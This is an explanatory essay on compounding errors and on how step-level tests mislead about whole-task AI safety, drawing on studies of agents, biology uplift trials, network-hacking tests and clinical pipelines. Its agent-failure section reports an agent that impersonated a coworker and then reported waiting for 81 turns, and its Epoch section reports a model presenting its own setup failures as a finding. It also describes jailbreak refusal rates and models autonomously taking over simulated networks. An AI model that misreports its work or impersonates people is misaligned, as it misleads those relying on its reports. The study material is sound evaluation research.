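An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time can finish a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it can finish a 693-step task just as often. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

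The formula assumes that p stays constant. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first word but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

The team then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop in accuracy came from new mistakes. Because the team controlled the number of planted errors, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. But models trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when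 every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning models can still build on a false belief or a damaged file. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. For the software and computer tasks, the study used labels that marked each step as correct or incorrect.

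| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent solves the task despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

These figures show that mistakes cluster, but they do not prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard task may itself cause many mistakes. With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong. If mistakes were independent and occurred at that rate, 25% of 28-step runs, the average length, would contain none. But the error rate until the first mistake is 3.0%, which means 43% of those runs would contain none. Multiplying average step accuracies therefore underestimates how many runs are free of mistakes, and does not show how badly some of the others go.

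Rahman and colleagues think software agents recovered more often because failed tests and error messages revealed their mistakes. Computer-use agents often detected a problem but had less feedback for fixing it. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct, so a person who checked only the end would often see no sign of a problem.

When a run fails, the cause is often an error made much earlier. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse a faulty table or a wrong assumption as if it were correct, and produce results that are consistent but wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed,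 but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Investigators can also misidentify where a failure began. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human labellers usually blamed a different agent. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to trace the errors in the 95 runs, so some of its judgements may be wrong. They also chose only failed runs, which can't show how often agents catch an error in time.

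### Correcting errors by voting and checking

Long chains of AI steps can succeed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

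MAKER makes a separate request to a language model for each move and includes only the information needed for that move, so old mistakes can't pile up in the model's input. It discards badly formatted answers, because they often contain other errors. It then keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

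pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose the model has a 99% chance of getting each move right. Without voting, it would make about 10,500 mistakes in about a million moves. If an answer is accepted only once it leads by three votes, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 34%. With a required lead of four, it is about 99%. A little extra checking at each step can make a long task much more likely to succeed.

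Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts its accuracy to about 16%. Voting also would not recover a symptom that a scribe's microphone failed to pick up. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the system the steps in advance, whereas a doctor or a software agent often has to work out the next step. Majority voting helped only slightly in the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

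Another approach is to train a model to find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in an agent's run, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on runs with labelled mistakes. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a test of software engineering. This method relies on the agent being able to try a task several times and discard the failures, so it would not help with actions the agent cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

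### Safety tests with and without scaffolds

A scaffold is software that divides up a task for a model, calls the model several times or combines its answers. If every added step made an AI less safe, scaffolds should lower its scores on safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers in total.

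| Scaffold | Change in the share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | −0.8 percentage points |
| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | −0.8 percentage points |
| The model splits the question among several copies and combines their answers | −7.3 percentage points |

The large drop came mainly from lost information. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split up a question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies answered a different question from the one on the test. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, Gringras reported that putting the options back reversed 40% to 89% of the drop.

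The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The earlier post gave 0.4% and 19.3%. A scaffold can cause harm and still explain little of the variation, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and most of the variation is between individual answers. When one of four conditions lowers safety by 7.3 points, it produces one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions but accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, splitting up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

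These results are evidence against the claim that each extra AI step lowers safety by a fixed proportion, because two of the three scaffolds added steps and hardly changed the average. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks, because the questions were short and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of its answers in the scaffold that had them. The model rarely had a long history of its own work in which errors could build up, unlike the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, whose software and computer runs averaged about 30 steps.

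## What AI safety tests of parts and of whole tasks have found

Most AI safety tests measure only part of the route to harm. Some put questions to a model and count the false, biased or dangerous answers. Others make forbidden requests and count the refusals, or set a single exercise, such as breaking into one program, and count the successes. Xia and Zhu (2024) criticised this focus on the model in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, using the example of a self-driving car that has to park. Testing how well the car's software recognises objects can't show that the car is safe, because it also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

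A refusal rate is a typical score of this kind. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance is probably lower, because similar tricks tend to fail together and OpenAI monitors users it considers high-risk. The score also doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone do damage.

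### A review of 791 measures

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers. The measures are meant to show whether an AI system meets ethical principles, most often fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The table shows the share of measures that assess each part of the system. The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures assess more than one part.

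| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Users' interaction with the output | 25.4% |
| Data and other input | 16.2% |

Only a few measures covered the full system, and many of those were of energy use or carbon emissions. The team found no case in which researchers had measured a component and then used data to trace the result to a harm users experienced.

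One measure in the review, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. Rismani and colleagues call this a measure of a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. To measure the harm itself, someone would have to find out who read the completions and how those readers were affected. Only 26.9% of the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer who used a measure without one would often not know whether the result was a reason to change anything.

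The database search ended in August 2023, so the review includes little about today's language models. It also covered only computing papers and left out medical trials that followed patients to an outcome. The review is good evidence that computing researchers seldom checked whether their measures predict harm, but it doesn't show what they would have found if they had.

### Why the logic reverses for misuse

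A high score on one step can make a protective service, such as cancer screening, look safer than it is, because a failure at any other necessary step still leaves the patient without treatment. A high score on one step of a planned attack can exaggerate the danger, because nobody gets hurt if the attacker fails at any other necessary step.

Suppose that an attack has four necessary steps, and that the percentages below are conditional success rates for a person with no special training.

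| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.25% |
| With AI that helps on steps 1 and 2 | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| With AI that helps on every step | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 23% |

The first AI's test results on steps 1 and 2 would look alarming, yet more than 99% of attempts would still fail. The second AI scores no better on those two steps, but it makes the attack about 90 times as likely to succeed as it was without AI. If the second row described a screening programme instead, fewer than one patient in 100 would benefit, and the same excellent results on steps 1 and 2 would not show this.

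Making a step certain to succeed can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 divided by the step's old success rate. Help with steps 1 and 2 can therefore raise the overall chance at most fourfold, while help with steps 3 and 4 could raise it a hundredfold. To judge the danger from a model that does well on a step, an evaluator needs to know how often people fail at that step without the model.

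Someone misusing a model can also try again, whereas a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed may get no second chance. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason, such as a lack of equipment.

Lists of steps can also lead evaluators to underestimate the danger, because an attacker may skip a step they treated as necessary or pay an expert to do it. Nate Silver made the same kind of mistake when he counted a fight at the party convention as a stage that Trump had to pass.

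### Biology questions and laboratory work

Developers worry that AI could teach people with little training to make biological weapons. Many of their tests consist of written questions, on which models now do very well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems. The best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

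Zhang and colleagues then tested what novices could do with such models in an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did one task, either with AI or with only the internet.

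Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may explain some of the difference. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in Bean's trial with medical scenarios.

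*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could attempt a task as often as they liked.

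| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% and 62.5%) and less likely to be due to chance. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team monitored. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry over to many later steps.

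The scores on written questions therefore did not predict the main laboratory result. Both studies used models from about the same period, so newer models can't explain the difference, but the participants and tasks did differ. The laboratory result is also imprecise because only nine people completed the core tasks. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

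After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that models from mid-2025 gave modest help at most. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since, which may help with steps where the older ones did not.

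Even someone who completed every task would have much left to do before they could cause harm. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone planning harm would have to find or build, and nobody tried to stop them. But a determined group might have more than eight weeks and include someone with training.

### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

In cybersecurity, testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared target and retrieve hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, uses these exercises but warns that they test skills only "in isolation". An attack on a company may take dozens of steps on many computers.

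The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

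Multiplying the exercise score across all 32 steps would have given a forecast that was far too low. If each step had an independent 73% chance of success, the model would complete all of them about once in 24,000 attempts. Succeeding 30% of the time requires an average success rate of about 96% per step. Many of the steps were presumably easier than an expert-level exercise, and a model that fails at a step can often try something else. The model could already complete the attack some of the time, even though its exercise score was low enough to look reassuring.

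*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model doubled the success rate of the earlier one. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, but the test network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

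The AI Security Institute then made the test harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

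| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute knew the models' records on earlier tests as well as almost anyone, but did not foresee the result.

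Tests by the security company Irregular help show how sudden the change was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, and on scenarios that require a complete attack.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
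| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once. Solving a task at least once is an easier standard than an average success rate, so comparing 20 of 22 with 59% exaggerates the difference between single tasks and complete attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges labeled "hard" than on those labeled "easy", so the labels were a poor guide to its results.

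Irregular's scores ranked the two models correctly, but the model that scored 27% on its attack scenarios failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the one that scored 59% succeeded every time. Long tasks can produce jumps like this because a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of completing all of them. A model that improves steadily at single steps may therefore seem harmless on a long task until shortly before it becomes reliable.

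The test's conditions limit what its results show. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not apply to the public versions. No security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. All the runs attacked the same network. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the model can reliably break into this network in these conditions, but they don't show what share of real companies it could break into.

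A real company may be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Its staff might notice the intruder within 15 hours, but many companies have weaker security, and a criminal can look for one of those. The price is unlikely to stop anyone, since 100 runs at $168 each would cost about $17,000.

The test is still relevant to one safety decision, which is whether OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. A model belongs there if it can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An exercise that tests a single skill can't show whether a model can do this. The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models can.

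Defenders can use the same skills, but after finding a weakness they must also confirm it, repair it and install the repair before an attacker gets in. British officials spent several weeks using AI to search government code for weaknesses, and DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to finding and fixing real ones. As in the screening programme, a weak later step leaves people exposed.

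### Benchmark scores and research work

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on tasks that its employees do, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning experiments. Graders mark the work against the standard they would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

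In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal scores on the index, and both averaged 65% on the real tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, Kelly Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

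So the index was a good guide to how the two October models compared, but even the highest score on it did not mean that a model could do the work. Two models with the same overall score can also have opposite strengths, and may do very differently on a job that depends on one subject. Lee divides the October models' scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

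The October test also had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scoring 100% instead of 0% on one task would raise a model's average by about 9 points, so the tie in October may not mean that the two models are equally good. Epoch's employees also wrote the standards, and another organisation might care about different things.

Another test of whole tasks also found uneven strengths. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering. Because a model with a high overall score can still do badly at a particular kind of work, employers probably have to test a model on their own tasks to know how well it will do them.

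Partial scores can also mislead. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the steps may have been correct, but a reader who trusted the report would have reached a false conclusion. Kelly Hong and her co-authors say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work that scored 65%.

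Such a report does damage only if someone acts on it. If an editor at Epoch notices the mistake, it wastes an hour or two. If a developer relies on a similar report to decide that a model is safe to release, the harm could be far greater, even though the task score is the same.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

The participants in Bean's medical trial and the novices in Zhang's misuse study both achieved less with the models than the models could achieve alone. This shortfall reduces the benefit of AI in medicine, but it also reduces the danger of misuse, so an AI that becomes easier to use can become more dangerous even if its knowledge stays the same.

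When an AI agent carries out every step itself, nothing is lost between a model's advice and a person's attempt to follow it. This may be why single-skill scores exaggerated the danger in biology but not in cybersecurity. The novices in the laboratory had to do the work themselves, while the models on the simulated networks operated without human help. The comparison covers only two fields and different generations of models, so other explanations are possible.

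Whole-task tests of misuse also measure a surrogate for harm, just as the time it takes to report an X-ray is a surrogate for patient outcomes. Medical researchers can check a surrogate by running trials that count deaths, but no one can ethically run the equivalent trial for misuse, which would give AI to a random half of would-be attackers and count the victims. For rare disasters, there may also be no past cases to learn from.

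For common crimes, it is at least possible to watch what happens. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch analysis of whether better AI hacking is affecting people's lives. It apparently found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. The analysis dates from October, before the Zero Energy result. The count may be flat because safeguards work, because criminals have been slow to adopt the models, or because victims have not yet noticed the attacks.

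Averages are also more useful in medicine than in studies of misuse. A screening programme that helps most women and fails a few may be well worth having. With misuse, one success could matter more than thousands of failures, and the person who succeeds is unlikely to be typical. Hong's laboratory trial measured the average effect on novices, mostly undergraduates, so it could not show how much the same models would help a skilled and patient group.

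The two fields should also read a null result differently. A hospital can reasonably wait for better evidence before buying a tool that showed no clear benefit in a medical trial, but a developer may take an uplift trial that finds no clear danger as permission to release the model. The uplift trial therefore needs to be large enough to rule out a dangerous effect. If 6.6% of people complete the laboratory work with or without AI, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, or six times as many in total as Hong's, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. Hong's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and appeared six months later, when developers already had newer models to test.

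## Mapping and modelling a pipeline before it is used

Trials of whole pipelines are slow, and a faulty tool can hurt people while researchers wait for the results. A hospital can find many faults before using the tool. Staff begin by naming the harm they want to prevent, such as a patient dying because nobody answered an urgent message. They then draw every stage between the input and that outcome, including each handoff from one person or program to another. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, recommends mapping who will use the tool, when they will see its output, how they will act on it and what other work they have to do at the same time.

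The next step is to measure how often each stage succeeds when given the actual output of the stage before it. Before launch, the hospital can run the AI on past cases and time staff responses to the messages they get now. Multiplying these conditional success rates gives an estimate of the success rate of the whole pipeline, and the sample sizes show how uncertain that estimate is. Hospitals will seldom find the rates for the later stages in published research. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found verified measurements of workflow or process in only 13 records (4.7%).

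### An AI that sorts urgent messages

Suppose a clinic wants an AI to pick out urgent messages from patients, such as one from a man with chest pain. The AI has to recognise the message as urgent, the software has to send it to the right nurse, the nurse has to read it in time, and someone has to act on it. The table shows how many of 1,000 urgent messages would get through each stage, using invented success rates.

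| Stage | Success rate | Messages lost at this stage | Total failures if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as urgent | 0.96 | 40 | 339 |
| Routed to the right nurse | 0.98 | 19 | 352 |
| Read in time | 0.75 | 235 | 153 |
| Acted on | 0.90 | 71 | 294 |

About 365 of the 1,000 messages fail, even though the AI recognises 96% of them. If the clinic buys an AI that recognises 99%, about 345 still fail. If it keeps the old AI and gets nurses to read 90% of the messages in time, about 238 fail. Even a perfect AI would prevent only about 26 failures, because the later stages would lose 14 of the 40 extra messages it recognised.

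The better AI may not prevent any failures if it recognises more urgent messages by flagging more messages of every kind, because nurses would then have a longer list to read. If the share of flagged urgent messages they read in time fell from 75% to below about 73%, there would be more failures than before.

The total is also uncertain. If the clinic estimates each rate pᵢ from a separate sample of nᵢ messages, the standard error of the product, as a fraction of the product, is about

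√(sum over the stages of (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (nᵢ × pᵢ)).

With 100 messages for each stage, this is about 7%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 280 to 450 failures. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the reading stage, so the clinic would learn most by checking more messages there. It can decide what to fix without a precise total, though. The samples suggest that nurses read at most about 83% of messages in time and that the AI recognised at least about 90%. Even at those limits, slow reading would lose more messages than the AI would.

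A failed message doesn't always harm the patient, who may telephone or go to hospital instead. The clinic also needs to know what would happen without the AI. Suppose that nurses now read messages in the order they arrive, reach 60% of the urgent ones in time and act on 90% of those. Then 460 of every 1,000 urgent messages fail. The AI would prevent about 95 of those failures, even though more than a third of urgent messages would still fail.

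### Hazard analysis

The four rates cover only the failures that someone thought to measure. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a whole system, including its people, could cause harm. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed one of the most influential versions. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on this work, quotes her principle that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

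*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to switch off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adds that the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour although every component had performed as designed. The software would have passed any test based on its requirements, though one could call it faulty because those requirements were incomplete.

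Leveson and Thomas give four conditions for analysing the parts of a system separately. The parts must operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on one another. An analyst must also be able to study their interactions two at a time and combine the results. The message sorter does not meet the third condition, because nurses who see many false alarms may start to ignore the AI's flags.

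Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), describes a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or machines. Each controller acts on something and gets feedback about it. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw the controllers and their connections. They then ask how each action could be unsafe. The table applies this step to the message sorter.

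| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The AI doesn't flag a message about chest pain |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The AI flags so many routine messages that nurses stop hurrying |
| It comes too early or too late | The AI flags a message after the last nurse has gone home |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A nurse closes the case after one unanswered phone call |

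Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen and write requirements to prevent it. For example, two nurses may each assume that the other is checking the evening messages. *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults*, a study in China, describes a similar problem. A doctor interviewed for the study said that someone must be responsible for checking a risk alert, or it "may just stay in the system".

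*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE keeps the four main steps but widens the list of losses to include harms such as a loss of privacy. It also requires analysts to consider how an AI's abilities may change after an update and how its role can change. For example, an alert that doctors are free to ignore is advice, but if their hospital orders them to follow it, the AI is in effect controlling the doctors.

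One of the team's three case studies was a Dutch system, still in development, to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The model could pass an accuracy audit, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misunderstood a correct one. Analysts can trace such a death back through the diagram to gaps in the data, poor training of the model or the doctor's misunderstanding. Two of these may also cause harm only in combination, which an audit of any one part would miss.

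The evidence that hazard analysis works better than older methods comes largely from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Rismani and colleagues did not compare PHASE with another method or test whether it prevented harm. They warn that PHASE takes time and expertise, and that its results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions. They suggest that several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

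Researchers disagree about how much STPA costs to use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main obstacle to its wider use and presents a tool that uses a language model to do some of the work. The developers then applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors.

STPA also finds what could go wrong without estimating how often it will. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to AI that learns by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case method. A clinic with a list of 50 hazards still needs measurements to decide which to deal with first.

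### Components from different companies

An AI product often combines parts from several companies, none of which can see the whole pipeline. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) propose that auditors study how these parts change one another's behaviour. They call the combined effect a "cascade".

Their example is an imaginary chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. A classifier from another company labels this a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee was briefly stressed but now has a formal report on file at work. The database found relevant messages, and the language model responded sensibly to the label it received.

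Auditors who examined only the language model would miss this problem, and those who examined only the finished chatbot might find the unnecessary report but not what led to it. Neumann and Singh want auditors to track data through each handoff, test different configurations, and check whether safety filters still work when other parts change. They also want auditors to establish who controls each part, because the company that notices a problem may be unable to fix it.

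This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that such audits find more problems than existing audits do. The new audits could also be very expensive. A chain of five components with four possible settings each has 1,024 configurations, and an AI agent that chooses its own tools may create a new chain for every task. Companies also have reasons to keep details secret, since publishing the instructions behind a safety filter could help people get around it.

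### Replacing one stage with a perfect one

A substitution test replaces the output of one stage with correct output, runs the rest of the pipeline as usual and measures how much the final result improves. The last column of the message sorter's table shows the calculated result of such a test, assuming that the other rates would stay the same. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) ran the test on a real image-captioning system.

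The system had three components. A detector listed words for the things in a picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker chose the best one. The team paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 pictures. They then ran the later components on the corrected output and asked people to rate the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
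|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. Testing all three corrections together cost $1,850, probably far less than improving the wrong component would have cost.

Correcting an early stage sometimes made the result worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model wrote a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Later stages may also be tuned to compensate for the usual mistakes of earlier ones, so a developer who improves one component should test the whole system again.

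A stage may be working badly even if a substitution test shows only a small gain. People could delete the language model's bad captions but not write better ones, so the rise from 57.8% to 59.3% probably understates how much a better language model would help. Nushi and colleagues concluded that the language model's weaknesses also limited the benefit of a better detector.

The method works best when people can read and correct what passes between stages. It is harder to use on stages carried out by people. To test what would happen if urgent messages were read perfectly, the clinic would have to free enough nurses to read every flagged message immediately, perhaps for a week or two. Simulating the extra nurses may be cheaper.

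### Simulating staff and capacity

A simulation runs patients through a computer model of the pipeline, day by day, with limits on staff time and other resources. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) used records of 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital. After 969 of them (5.0%), the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days.

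The team simulated a staff member who could see eight patients a day and try to prevent their return. Each working day, this person saw the available patients with the highest predicted risk. The team compared two statistical models and two simpler risk scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. The scores depend on how long the patient stayed, so they are available only on the day of discharge. The last three columns show how many of the patients this person saw went on to return.

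| Prediction method | AUC | When available | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with laboratory results | 0.854 | From the end of surgery | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Model without laboratory results | 0.728 | From the end of surgery | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.737 | Day of discharge | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | Day of discharge | 86 | 173 | 437 |

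Accuracy made a large difference when staff time was short. With visits only on Mondays, the model with laboratory results identified 66% more returning patients than the model without them. With visits from Monday to Friday, its advantage fell to 34%, because staff who see more patients can make up for a weaker model. If they could see everyone, all four methods would do equally well.

Timing also mattered, and AUC alone would not have revealed its effect. LACE was about as accurate as the model without laboratory results, but with visits only on Mondays it identified 91 returning patients instead of 155, because a patient who went home on a Tuesday had no LACE score on the Monday.

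The best choice depends on whether the hospital wants to identify more returning patients or save more money. Even the least accurate score identified more returning patients with visits five days a week than the most accurate model did with Monday visits alone. But after staff costs, the most accurate model saved an estimated $302,000 with Monday visits, while the other three methods saved between $181,000 and $273,000 with visits five days a week.

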